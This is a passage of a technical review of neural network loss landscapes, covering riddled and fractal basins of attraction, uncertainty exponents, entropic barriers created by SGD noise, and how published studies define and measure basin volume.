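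Networks that had already learned another task were much less sensitive by the straight-line test. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then continued on CIFAR-10, changing the weights of one copy near the beginning of this second stage. A change of 0.001% left the final networks 39.4 units apart, and a change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 units apart. Neither pair had a measurable barrier between them, so the straight-line test does not detect that tiny changes still moved the end point. The two copies were in different basins if each end point counts as its own attractor, but they may have been in the same one if the attractor is a whole linearly connected region.

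More pre-training did not always make a network less sensitive. The language model BERT was pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps, and the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, showed a similar pattern on mathematical word problems.

### Moving a trained network and retraining it

One can also disturb a trained network and see whether retraining returns it to the same solution. In *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Horoi, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this with image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the weights in a random direction by 25% to 100% of the weights' size, then retrained for 40 or 50 passes through the data.

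In two-dimensional maps of the retraining paths, networks that generalized well returned straight to the area around the original minimum. Networks that generalized poorly often moved outward first, and only some came back. This is weak evidence that solutions that generalize have larger basins of attraction. The maps compress millions of dimensions into two, and Horoi and colleagues did not test for barriers between the original and retrained networks. The better networks had also been trained with weight decay and randomly altered images, and the group retrained each network with its original optimizer, so the training method may explain the difference even if the basins are the same size.

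### The uncertainty exponent

If tiny changes at the start can alter the outcome, how precisely must we know the starting weights to predict it? Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, measured this by training pairs of networks whose starting weights differed by at most ε in each coordinate. The uncertain fraction f(ε) is the share of pairs that end at different attractors. Over a range of small ε it often follows a power law,

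f(ε) ∝ ε^φ,

where φ is the uncertainty exponent.

Suppose a smooth surface separates two basins. The two points in a pair can end differently only if the surface passes between them, so both must lie in a layer around it whose thickness is proportional to ε. The volume of this layer, and therefore the uncertain fraction, is also proportional to ε, which gives φ = 1.

A fractal boundary has detail at every scale, so its layer shrinks more slowly than a smooth boundary's as ε decreases. On a two-dimensional map, covering a boundary of fractal dimension D takes roughly ε^(−D) squares with sides of length ε. Their total area is proportional to ε^(2−D), so φ = 2 − D. A smooth curve has D = 1 and therefore φ = 1, and φ approaches 0 as D approaches 2.

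To halve f, we have to divide ε by 2^(1/φ):

| Exponent φ | Factor by which ε must shrink to halve f |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.080 | About 5,800 |
| 0.002 | About 3 × 10^150 |

In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained small networks using a grid of learning rates for their two layers and recorded whether each run converged or diverged. The boundary between the two outcomes was fractal, with fine structure over more than ten orders of magnitude in all six versions of the experiment, including one with a linear network. In one version, an axis of the grid was the average value of the starting weights.

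According to Ly and Gong, these boundaries have zero volume. A randomly chosen setting therefore almost always lies some distance from the boundary, and a sufficiently precise value of that setting determines the outcome.

### Riddled basins in a network with four weights

A riddled basin B(A) has positive volume, but every ball around every point in it, however small, also contains a positive volume of starting weights that lead elsewhere, so no distance from a starting point is safe.

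A basin cannot be riddled if its attractor attracts all points in some neighbourhood of itself. A run that converges to such an attractor enters the neighbourhood after finitely many steps. Gradient descent on a smooth loss is continuous, so runs from close enough starting points enter it too, and the basin contains a small ball around the original starting point. A riddled basin therefore requires an attractor that does not attract some points arbitrarily close to it. Milnor's definition allows this, because it only requires the basin to have positive volume.

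Ly and Gong found such an attractor in a network with two tanh units and four weights. It computes

f(x) = ½[b₁ tanh(√2 a₁x) + b₂ tanh(√2 a₂x)].

Ly and Gong trained a network with two tanh units on eight random data points, using all the data at every step so that the training steps involved no randomness. If the two units have equal weights, they also have equal gradients, so gradient descent never leaves the plane where a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the same is true of the plane where a₁ = −a₂ and b₁ = −b₂. From random starting weights, most runs approach one of these planes. With large steps, some runs diverge to infinity instead, and Ly and Gong count infinity as another attractor.

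With a step size of 2.7, when a run approaches the plane of equal units, its weights keep moving chaotically within the plane instead of settling at a minimum. Lyapunov exponents measure the average rate at which small differences in the weights grow or shrink per step. Within the plane, the largest exponent is 0.119, so nearby points move about 13% farther apart at each step. For differences that point out of the plane, the largest exponent is −0.019, so the distance to the plane shrinks by about 2% per step. The plane therefore attracts a positive volume of starting weights.

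The distance does not always shrink. Ly and Gong found that it grew over 28.9% of 32-step stretches, 9.8% of 128-step stretches and 0.7% of 512-step stretches. Some runs that come very close to the plane are therefore pushed away from it and end elsewhere.

These runs start in wedges whose tips touch the plane at unstable repeating orbits. Any run that later enters a wedge also leaves. Because the motion in the plane is chaotic, the starting points of such runs form more wedges throughout the basin. According to the theory of riddled basins, these wedges fill the basin with holes at every scale.

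For starting points at equal distances from the two planes, Ly and Gong measured an exponent of 0.080. At this exponent, halving the uncertain fraction requires starting weights about 5,800 times as precise. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits. If the power law held over the whole range, reducing ε from 1 to 10^(−16) would lower the uncertain fraction by a factor of only about 19.

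By Lebesgue's density theorem, for almost every start in any basin, the share of neighbouring starts that lead elsewhere tends to zero as the neighbourhood shrinks. This includes riddled basins, although there the share can fall extremely slowly. Ly and Gong's claim that no increase in precision restores reliable prediction is therefore true for practical purposes, but not in the mathematical limit.

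The evidence for riddling is strong in this network, but part of it is numerical. Ly and Gong prove that training never leaves the planes. They compute the Lyapunov exponents from long simulations and infer the unstable orbits from fluctuations in those exponents.

Riddling also depends on the step size. With the same network and loss function, a step size of 0.1 showed no riddling. At 1, the map had both solid and riddled regions. At 3, the chaotic motion was only temporary, and many runs eventually diverged.

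### 1,772 destinations in an image network

Ly and Gong then looked for the same behaviour in VGG-12, an image network they reduced to 12,036 weights. They trained it using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, for 30 passes through a set of handwritten digits in which half of the labels were wrong. They kept the batches in the same order in every run, so on a CPU the starting weights completely determined the outcome.

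During training, the weights of some units in the last hidden layer shrank towards zero. A tanh unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero has a zero gradient, so its weights stay at zero. Ly and Gong identified each destination by the set of units whose weights had a norm below 0.01 at the end of training. On a 255 × 255 grid of starting weights, they found 1,772 destinations, and the starting points that led to different destinations were thoroughly mixed together.

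They then drew starting weights from smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of one point on the map. As the neighbourhoods shrank by ten orders of magnitude, the uncertain fraction did not measurably fall, and the fitted exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002. Even if the exponent were 0.002, halving the uncertain fraction would require starting weights 10^150 times as precise. When they flipped only the last binary digit of one weight, the two runs ended at different destinations 47.7% of the time.

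This figure also tells us how the outcomes are distributed around that point. If destination i has probability pᵢ, two independent runs end at different destinations with probability

f = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ².

Here the sum of the squares is 0.523. The largest pᵢ lies between this number and its square root, so a run reaches the most common destination with a probability of 52% to 72%. We cannot predict where a single run will end, but the destinations are far from equally likely.

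These destinations are not separate low-loss pieces, because the network can move from one to another. As in Nguyen's proof, an idle unit can take over the weights of an active one at constant loss, and the active unit can then vanish in its place. There can also be many destinations, since a layer of only 11 units has 2,048 possible sets of vanished units.

Networks trained from almost identical starting weights still gave different predictions for about 2.9% of inputs, and this share did not fall as the starting weights moved closer together. Apart from runs in which the whole network collapsed to zero, the networks had similar test accuracy, averaging 97.6%.

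A flat curve over ten orders of magnitude does not prove that the basins are riddled, because ordinary chaos could produce the same curve even if the basins had no holes at the smallest scales. After a finite number of steps, the final weights are a continuous function of the starting weights, so almost every start has a neighbourhood in which all runs reach the same destination by the end of training. That neighbourhood may be too small for computer arithmetic to resolve. Thirty passes through 60,000 images in batches of 128 take about 14,000 steps, and a small difference that grew by just 0.5% per step would grow by a factor of about 10^30 in that time.

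Ly and Gong could not verify the conditions for riddling in the deep network, because the stability calculations are infeasible at that size. They describe the results as signatures consistent with riddling and call riddling a candidate explanation. They found similar signs in about 500,000 training runs, including some with ResNets, BERT, ReLU units and other optimizers. Without the wrong labels, the exponent for VGG-12 was −0.003 ± 0.007.

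The learning rate also mattered when BERT was fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Pairs of networks disagreed on 27% of inputs when trained at a nearly optimal rate, and on 0.1% at a rate 500 times lower. In most of the experiments, however, the small learning rates that made outcomes reproducible also made training less effective.

### Smooth basins in sphere packings

The soft-disk packings described earlier look like a counterexample because their steepest-descent basins are smooth. Suryadevara and colleagues tested two fast optimizers on them: FIRE, which adds momentum to steepest descent, and L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature to choose better steps. The table shows how often each optimizer sent a starting point to the wrong minimum.

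| Number of disks | Wrong with FIRE | Wrong with L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 30% | About 60% |
| 64 or more | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| 128 (one map of 640,000 starts) | 100% | 100% |

Plain gradient descent with a published rule for adjusting the step size also failed at larger sizes, although its maps still looked fairly smooth. It could reach 98% accuracy with much smaller steps, but this took far longer than a specialized equation solver. For L-BFGS, lowering the maximum step size instead reduced accuracy, from about 62% to 1% with eight disks.

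The optimizers were reliable only when they started close to a minimum. The group found the same for a three-dimensional model of particles that both attract and repel each other.

On two-dimensional maps of 128 disks, the basin boundaries had an average fractal dimension of 1.17 with the accurate solver and 1.34 with L-BFGS. By the formula above, the uncertainty exponents are 0.83 and 0.66. Halving the uncertain fraction would therefore require starting positions 2.3 times as precise with the accurate solver and 2.9 times as precise with L-BFGS. Even the distorted L-BFGS maps have exponents far above the near-zero values that Ly and Gong report.

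Suryadevara and colleagues also measured the volumes of five basins for each number of disks. On average, these basins were larger under both FIRE and L-BFGS than under steepest descent. They had been picked by drawing random starts, which favours large basins, so the two optimizers make large basins look even larger. Other basins must have become smaller, because the optimizers found no new minima and the volumes of all basins add up to a fixed total.

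Suryadevara and colleagues warn against using fractal basins to explain why neural network training is sensitive to its starting point, and they cite *The Butterfly Effect*, by Kwok and colleagues, as one example. But Kwok and colleagues measured that sensitivity directly, and their result does not depend on any claim about fractals.

The smooth basins in packings are compatible with Ly and Gong's results because the two studies concern different optimizers. In the physics of packings, steepest descent defines the basin, so it is an error if FIRE reaches a different minimum. Neural network researchers want to know where their own optimizer ends up, so their definition of a basin includes the optimizer's large steps. Ly and Gong's maps describe gradient descent with large steps, and their four-weight network has no riddled basins when the steps are small.

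We can't infer from the packings what the steepest-descent basins of a deep network look like. Suryadevara and colleagues note that even continuous steepest descent on a smooth function can produce fractal basins, as others have reported for some constraint satisfaction problems.

### Basins as probabilities

Under SGD, a basin is no longer a set of starts, because each start θ₀ has only a probability p_A(θ₀) of ending at attractor A. We can still relate this probability to ordinary basins. Once we fix the order of the data and all other random choices, SGD becomes a deterministic optimizer. For each such set of choices ω, it has an ordinary basin B_ω(A), and p_A(θ₀) is the probability that a random ω puts θ₀ inside it. If μ is the initialization distribution, then

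probability of ending at A = average of p_A(θ₀) over starts = average of μ(B_ω(A)) over ω.

The size of a basin under SGD is therefore the average size of the basins for all possible data orders.

A split run tests how concentrated the probabilities are after k steps. Two continuations from θ_k reach the same attractor with probability Σ_A p_A(θ_k)², where p_A(θ_k) is the probability that the rest of training, starting from θ_k, leads to attractor A. This sum is close to 1 only if a single attractor has almost all the probability. Each p_A changes during a run, but its average over the noise in the next step equals its current value. Early training thus settles which attractor a particular run will reach, without making any attractor more likely across all runs.

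Frankle and colleagues' results fit this description, but they do not give p_A, because the straight-line test does not sort networks into separate attractors. To estimate p_A, we first have to choose non-overlapping outcomes, such as the functions that Mingard and colleagues counted or the sets of vanished units in VGG-12.

To make a basin a set again, we can choose a level q and include every start θ₀ with p_A(θ₀) of at least q. For q above one half, no start belongs to two basins, but some may belong to none. If we treat tiny changes to the weights as the noise, the point that Ly and Gong examined is in the basin of its most common destination at q = 0.5 and in no basin at q = 0.95.

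A riddled basin still has a well-defined volume, and we can estimate its share of the initialization distribution by training from random starts. If 20% of 10,000 independent runs end at A, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, whatever the shape of the basin. But we can't measure how far a start is from the edge of a riddled basin, because every ball around the start contains points outside the basin.

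## Why training stays in place when no loss barrier blocks the way

SGD seldom moves the weights along the low-loss paths between trained networks. The slope along these paths is close to zero, so we might expect the noise in SGD to carry the weights along them in a random walk.

On the paths between trained networks that Di Carlo and colleagues examined, the loss stays low, but it rises more steeply to either side in the middle of the path than near the trained networks, so the low-loss region is narrower there. Noise in training keeps moving the weights off the path to where the loss is higher. Steepest descent then moves them partly back to the path and partly along it, towards the wider end. Over many repetitions, this pushes the weights steadily away from the narrow middle, an effect Di Carlo and colleagues call an entropic barrier.

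### A push that comes from noise

Their model has two weights and the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x².

Here y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from the floor, and g(y) is the curvature of the walls. The loss is 0 everywhere on the floor, so no loss barrier separates any two points on it. The weights follow gradient flow with added noise:

dx/dt = −g(y) x + noise and dy/dt = −½ g′(y) x² + noise.

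The noise has temperature T, which means that on its own it would increase each weight's variance by 2T per unit of time.

Suppose x changes much faster than y. At a fixed y, the noise adds 2T to the variance of x per unit of time and the walls remove 2g(y) times the variance, so the two balance when the average of x² is T/g(y). Putting this average into the second equation gives

average dy/dt = −½ g′(y) · T/g(y) = −d/dy [(T/2) ln g(y)].

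So y moves as if the floor had height (T/2) ln g(y), although the floor is flat. After a long time, the probability density of y is proportional to exp(−½ ln g(y)), or 1/√g(y). A run therefore spends half as much time where the walls are four times as curved.

Di Carlo and colleagues drop the factor ½ from their own V when they give the effective height as T ln g(y). *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the factor in its derivation of the force for the same kind of valley. The omission doubles the predicted force but does not change its direction or affect the experiments.

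With n stiff directions, meaning directions in which the loss curves steeply, the effective heights add up and the density becomes

P(y) ∝ 1/√(g₁(y) g₂(y) ⋯ gₙ(y)).

If 1,000 stiff directions each become 1% more curved, the density falls by a factor of 1.01^500, or about 145. A loss barrier of about 5T would have the same effect. With the formula as printed, the factor would be about 21,000.

Real networks may have far more stiff directions than that. In the model, each stiff direction adds T/2 to the average loss, whatever its curvature, so we can estimate their number from the loss caused by noise. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and found that its loss rose in proportion to the final learning rate over much of the range they tested. From the slope, they estimated about 5 million stiff directions. With that many, an increase of 0.0002% in every curvature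 would lower the density by about the same factor of 145.

Temperature affects the two kinds of barrier differently. A loss barrier of height Δ lowers the density by a factor of exp(Δ/T), which grows quickly as T falls. The factor of 145 does not depend on T, because the push and the random motion along the valley weaken by the same factor as T falls. Lowering T only slows movement along the valley.

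### Curvature on the paths between image networks

Di Carlo and colleagues trained copies of Wide ResNet-16-4, a 16-layer image network with extra-wide layers, from different random starting weights for 200 passes through CIFAR-10. They then connected pairs of the trained networks with paths found by AutoNEB, the automated nudged elastic band method that Draxler and colleagues introduced.

They measured curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, its trace is their sum, and its determinant is their product. The full matrix is too large to store, so they estimated the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, and the trace from the gradients on individual examples. For one path they also estimated the leading eigenvalues from 1,024 training examples.

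The loss fell between each end network and the next point on the chain, then stayed roughly constant. The trace and the largest eigenvalue both rose sharply towards the interior, and on the path that was measured more fully, all the estimated eigenvalues rose together. This last result matters most for the model because the density depends on the product of the curvatures, which neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue determines.

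The curvature kept rising where the loss was already constant, so Di Carlo and colleagues reject the lower loss on the path as the explanation for the bump in curvature. It was a possible explanation because curvature often rises as training lowers the loss.

The amount of training is another possible cause. The end networks had 200 passes of noisy training to drift towards flatter places, while the points on the chain had at most 25. The path search also minimizes the loss and ignores curvature, so a flatter path between the same networks may exist. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods favour certain paths, though they found a similar bump on straight lines between related networks. As with loss barriers, a bump on one path gives only an upper bound on the barrier along the best path, and a search that penalized curvature as well as loss would give a tighter bound.

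### Holding SGD on the path

A bump in curvature matters only if SGD responds to it. To test this, the group started networks at points along one path and repeated two steps:

1. Take 15 ordinary steps of SGD.
2. Move the weights to the nearest point on the path.

Returning the network to the path after every step would remove the effect, because a network exactly on the floor has x = 0, and the push −½ g′(y) x² is zero until noise moves it up a wall. Even 15 steps give only part of the push. At the learning rate of 0.02 used in most of these runs, the model implies that after 15 steps the variance reaches more than 99% of its final value in a direction of curvature 10, but only about 6% in a direction of curvature 0.1.

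With batches of 16 examples, the networks drifted back to the nearest end of the path, and those that started deeper inside took longer. On the last stretch they moved uphill, because the loss at the end network was slightly higher than at the next point on the chain. Plain loss minimization cannot explain this. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD at a fixed learning rate instead minimizes the free energy

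F = U − T S,

where U is the average training loss and S is the entropy of the distribution of weights, a measure of how widely they spread. A higher loss can then be worth accepting if it comes with enough extra room.

The drift was faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates. Di Carlo and colleagues measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so longer steps alone do not explain the effect of the learning rate. Both effects fit the usual approximation that temperature is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size.

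The simple model matches the measurements only qualitatively. It predicts a drift time proportional to the batch size B, but the measured time grew roughly exponentially with B. The uphill stretch may be part of the reason. Larger batches weaken the push from noise but not the slope that opposes it, so the net drift slows more than proportionally.

Networks trained with Adam or with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, returned faster than those trained with plain SGD. The group concludes that these optimizers respond more strongly to curvature. But momentum also speeds up movement along any steady slope, about tenfold at the common setting of 0.9, and the group's measure of time does not correct for this.

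Without the second step, SGD left the path. The experiment therefore shows a push along the path, but not that this push keeps ordinary training in place. An unconstrained network might get around a narrow stretch through some of the many other flat directions.

### Curvature barriers between related runs

Di Carlo and colleagues also split runs of ResNet-20 after k shared passes through the data, as Frankle and colleagues had done, and measured loss and curvature along the straight line between the final networks. The loss barrier again shrank quickly as k increased, but the bump in the largest eigenvalue persisted at larger k. The same pattern held for ResNet-20 and the deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. They suggest that loss barriers determine early in training which broad region a run enters, while entropic barriers matter more for where it settles.

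Their comparison divides the highest value on the line by the lowest, for loss and for curvature separately. We can't tell from these ratios which barrier affects training more. Doubling only the largest curvature would lower the density by 29%, while raising a million curvatures by 1% each would lower it by a factor of more than 10^2,000 and barely change the largest curvature. To compare the two barriers, we would need the temperature and the change in the product of all the stiff curvatures.

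### Regions that training leaves only after a long time

The same product determines the volume of the low-loss set. At position y along the valley, the set contains every point with

½(g₁x₁² + ⋯ + gₙxₙ²) ≤ c.

This is an ellipsoid with half-widths √(2c/gᵢ), so its volume is proportional to 1/√(g₁g₂⋯gₙ), as is the density P(y). In this model, the share of time that a noisy run spends in each part of the valley equals that part's share of the low-loss volume, for any threshold c. The factor of 145 is therefore a ratio of volumes as well as of probabilities.

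Low-loss volume can therefore influence where a run stays, rather than which starting weights lead there. Suppose two wide chambers are joined by a narrow passage, forming one low-loss piece. If a typical run takes 10 million steps to get through the passage, a run of 100,000 steps has about a 1% chance of leaving the chamber it first enters. The chambers are effectively two minima for runs of that length, but one minimum for runs of a billion steps.

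This suggests a third definition of a minimum, as a region that training leaves only after a very long time. Physicists call such a region metastable. More precisely, runs that enter the region should settle into its interior within a recurrence time and, with high probability, stay in the region until a much longer escape time. *Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability* (2018), which uses these terms, proves that gradient descent with small steps and weak enough noise of equal strength in every direction stays near a minimum for a time that can be exponential in the number of weights. The theorem requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, so it does not cover the flat valleys of large networks.

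The number of such regions depends on the noise and how long training runs. Without noise, gradient flow stays at whichever point of a flat valley floor it reaches, so every point on the floor is its own region. With noise and unlimited time, a run can visit the whole connected valley and eventually cross loss barriers too.

Theories of the long run can miss entropic barriers. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* uses energies to rank whole connected sets of zero-gradient points. Differences in energy make some sets more likely than others by factors that grow exponentially as the step size shrinks. The ranking leaves out an entropic barrier inside one of these sets, because the barrier's factor is large only because many directions narrow at once and does not grow exponentially as the step size shrinks.

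### SGD noise has a direction

Density matches volume exactly only if the noise is equally strong in every direction, and SGD's noise is not. Describing that noise by a single temperature η/B is also an approximation. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) reports that Fioresi and colleagues measured a separate temperature for each layer and found a more complicated dependence on η and B than the ratio η/B.

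Near a minimum, the noise from small batches is often roughly proportional to the Hessian, so it is stronger in stiff directions. If its temperature in direction i is kgᵢ for some constant k, the average of xᵢ² is k in every stiff direction. The push along the valley becomes

average dy/dt = −(k/2) d/dy [g₁(y) + ⋯ + gₙ(y)].

Noise proportional to the Hessian makes training drift, on average, towards a smaller trace (the sum of the curvatures), while equal noise in the stiff directions makes it drift towards a smaller determinant (their product). Wei and Schwab (2019) derived both results in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks*.

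Low-loss volume does not always predict where training stays. Suppose a valley has two stiff directions, with curvatures 1 and 50 at one point and 10 and 10 at another. The products of the curvatures are 50 and 100, so the low-loss set is about 1.4 times as large in cross-section at the first point. But the sums are 51 and 20, so noise proportional to the Hessian favours the second point.

SGD noise may also be absent along the valley. A batch gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's outputs on the batch, so at a minimizer it has no component in a direction that leaves all those outputs unchanged. If a network fits every example exactly under squared loss, all the coefficients in that sum are zero. SGD then stops wherever it reaches the valley floor, even without an entropic barrier. In practice, cross-entropy loss, weight decay and random changes to the images preserve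 some noise.

### Slow drift along the minimizers

Noise that pushes a network only up the walls of a valley can still move it along the valley. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analyze this drift for any pattern of noise when the learning rate η is very small. The network takes about 1/η² steps to drift a substantial distance, while jumping between separate basins should take at least about exp(1/η) steps. Ignoring constants, at η = 0.01 the drift takes 10,000 steps and a jump should take at least about 10^43.

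In one of their examples, label noise adds a fresh random error to the correct answer at every step. Under squared loss, this noise is exactly proportional to the Hessian at the minimizers, and the drift steadily lowers its trace. When the noise is equal in all directions, the drift lowers the logarithm of the product of the nonzero curvatures, which agrees with the derivation above. Their corollary gives a coefficient of ½ for this case, but their main theorem gives ¼, which matches the effective height (T/2) ln g.

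In the linear network with one hidden unit, each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is the remaining error. Without label noise, r goes to zero and a² − b² stops changing. If the target is 1.5 or 0.5 at random, r stays near ±0.5 and a² − b² keeps shrinking. At η = 0.01, a² − b² halves in about 27,000 steps, which moves the weights from (2, 0.5) to about (1.52, 0.66) and lowers the curvature from 4.25 to 2.74. Halving η makes the same drift take four times as many steps.

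The run never reaches the branch where both weights are negative, because a + b keeps its sign at this step size. With two hidden units, the ring of minimizers a = b = (cos t, sin t) connects the branches. The loss and curvature are the same everywhere on the ring, so there is neither a loss barrier nor an entropic one. Training with this label noise still never moves around the ring, because each step changes the length of a + b but not its direction. Noise in all directions would move the weights around it. So if training doesn't follow a low-loss path, that is not by itself evidence of an entropic barrier.

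Drift can also lead to sharper solutions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD tends toward minimizers where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch. In the deep linear networks they solve, these are the flattest minimizers when the label noise is equally strong in every output, but SGD can settle at much sharper ones when the noise is uneven.

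A network with one hidden unit and two outputs is enough to show this. The input is 1 or −1, and the targets are 0.1 and 1 times the input. If the input weight is a, an exact fit requires output weights 0.1/a and 1/a. The sum of the curvatures is then 2a² + 1.01/a², which has its minimum of 2.84 at a² = 0.71. With label noise of variance 1 in the first output only, the average squared gradient is a² + 0.01/a². This is lowest at a² = 0.1, where the sum of the curvatures is 10.3. But the product of the curvatures is smaller at a² = 0.1 than at a² = 0.71, so the low-loss set is 22% larger in cross-section at a² = 0.1, even though that solution is sharper as measured by the sum.

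As Xu and colleagues made the label noise more uneven, they found the same tendency towards sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers. In one experiment, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening.

Image networks move along their valleys during training. Wei and Schwab trained a ResNet18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate. From points along each run, they continued training without noise until the loss was about 0.005, then measured the loss along straight lines between successive results. After the first few passes through the data, the loss stayed low along the whole chain of 2,700 points for the ResNet18 and 4,020 for the VGG-16. Validation loss varied along the chain, so the networks' ability to generalize changed while they stayed in one connected low-loss region.

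Training may also settle because its noise weakens. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits and switched to full-batch gradient descent at different times. They compared the final networks by which test images each one misclassified. Early switches led to different solutions, and later switches led to flatter ones. After a point they call the freezing time, all switches led to similar solutions. Freezing usually happened by the time the network classified every training example correctly, and it happened later when η/B was larger. They propose that loss barriers between valleys grow during training while the flattening landscape weakens the noise, so runs can stop changing valleys even without an entropic barrier.

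The evidence from language models is limited to early training, where the entropic push appears to be weak. With very small steps, progress along a valley depends only on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a difference in loss between runs with equal sums would be a sign of this push from noise. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 for up to 5,000 steps, then brought all runs to the same final rate over another 3,000 steps. Runs with equal sums had nearly equal losses, slightly lower for the smaller rates, which suggests that the valley narrows only a little. They expect the push could strengthen later in training if the valley walls grow steeper.

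## Which region published basin volumes measure

Several research groups have reported that solutions that generalize well have larger basins than solutions that don't. The region they measured is often not the one they defined, because the boundary of a basin may lie far from the trained network in a space of millions of dimensions, while the loss close to the network takes little compute to evaluate. To interpret a ratio of two basin volumes, we need to know which region the researchers measured as well as how they defined a basin.

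### A box inside a flat region

Researchers were already comparing minima by size in the 1990s. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber choose a tolerable training error and call all weights within that limit "acceptable minima", whether or not a lower point lies nearby. A flat minimum is then a low-loss piece, a large connected region of acceptable minima. Their later article, *Flat Minima* (1997), also describes it as a low-loss piece, "a large connected region in weight space where the error remains approximately constant".

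Their algorithm measures only part of that piece, as they state. For simplicity, they place a box around the current weights, with each edge parallel to one weight axis. All weights can move at once, each by up to half the length of its edge, without raising the error above the tolerated level. Training minimizes the error while maximizing the box's volume.

The box can be much smaller than the piece, even in a straight valley. Suppose the loss is low wherever two weights x and y differ by at most 0.1, with x between −5 and 5. This diagonal strip has an area of 2. The largest box around a point in the middle has sides of length 0.1 and an area of 0.01, because raising x and lowering y by more than 0.05 each would leave the strip.

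Hochreiter and Schmidhuber calculate the size of the box from the first derivatives of the network's outputs, rather than searching for its edges. They require that the outputs change by no more than a small amount within the box, which is a stricter condition than low error.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) formalize the original wording. For a minimum θ and a tolerance ε, they measure the volume of the largest connected set that contains θ and has loss below L(θ) + ε everywhere. They prove that this volume is infinite for every nontrivial minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so this measure cannot rank those minima.

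### From attraction basins to curvature

In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) begin with basins of attraction under gradient flow and argue that the basins of good minima take up nearly all the volume. As evidence, they trained two image networks from four initialization distributions, six times each, and every run generalized well.

These runs provide evidence about attraction basins for the optimizer used. But basin size can't explain why the runs ended in good minima, because a basin's share of the initialization distribution is by definition how often training ends there. The sample is also small. With 95% confidence, six good runs from one distribution rule out only that more than 39% of its initializations lead to bad minima, and all 48 runs together rule out an average above 6% across the distributions.

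To explain the result, Wu and colleagues needed an independent measure of basin size. They write that a basin's volume is global and hard to estimate, but that a large basin often has a flat valley around its attractor. They therefore use the product of the k largest Hessian eigenvalues at the solution as an inverse volume. For a larger network, they use the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. To find bad solutions, they added wrongly labelled images to the training data. These solutions had much larger eigenvalues than the good ones.

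This shows that the low-loss region is narrower near the bad solutions, but not that fewer starting weights lead to them. In the one-dimensional landscape from the beginning, the curvature is 0 at the left minimum, x = 1, and 1/8 at the right minimum, x = 6. An inverse volume based on curvature therefore makes the left minimum infinitely large, even though the right one has a basin of attraction four times as long. Wu and colleagues call the Hessian only a rough estimate and say that a better, non-local quantity is needed.

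Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also start from a region defined by an optimizer. They consider gradient flow with equally strong noise in every direction and let it run forever. At temperature 1, the probability of finding the weights in the "bowl of attraction" D around a minimum is proportional to

∫_D e^(−C(ω)) dω,

where C is the training loss summed over all examples, plus weight decay. The bowls fill the whole weight space without overlapping, as attraction basins do. But the factor e^(−C) is tiny wherever the loss is high, so nearly all of the integral comes from the bottom of the bowl.

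We can calculate the integral for the one-dimensional landscape by setting C to n times the loss, which assumes n examples and no weight decay. The left bowl has 45% of the total with 100 examples and 72% with 10,000. The second figure is close to the left piece's 71% share of the low-loss set at c = 0.0001. In both cases, the left bowl's share of evenly spread starting points is 20%. The integral is therefore taken over a basin of attraction, but its value follows the low-loss volume.

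In their main text, Smith and Le replace the integral with an approximation based on the curvature at the minimum. They compute this approximation for a linear classifier with 785 parameters. They rely on intuition from such simple cases for deep networks, where the full Hessian is too large to compute.

One can also combine the two definitions and count only weights that drain to the minimum and have a loss below c. At low thresholds, adding the basin condition often leaves the low-loss piece unchanged. Above the lowest pass, it divides a merged piece along the basin boundaries, so at c = 1 the one-dimensional landscape again has regions of length 2 and 8.

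Volume calculations usually omit the draining condition. If we approximate the loss by a paraboloid, the region below the threshold is an ellipsoid like the one in the valley model, with a volume inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the curvatures. If a direction has zero curvature, the region extends endlessly along it, so the product is zero and the volume is infinite. Leaving that direction out of the product would wrongly treat the region as having no extent there. A common fix is to add a constant to every curvature, which represents weight decay or the limited spread of the starting weights.

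### A basin without an optimizer or a threshold

Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, use "basin" for yet another region, a closed convex set of weights that meets two conditions. For every loss threshold, the points in the set with loss at or below that threshold form one connected set, and all local minima in the set have the same loss. They stress that this definition is geometric and doesn't depend on any optimizer.

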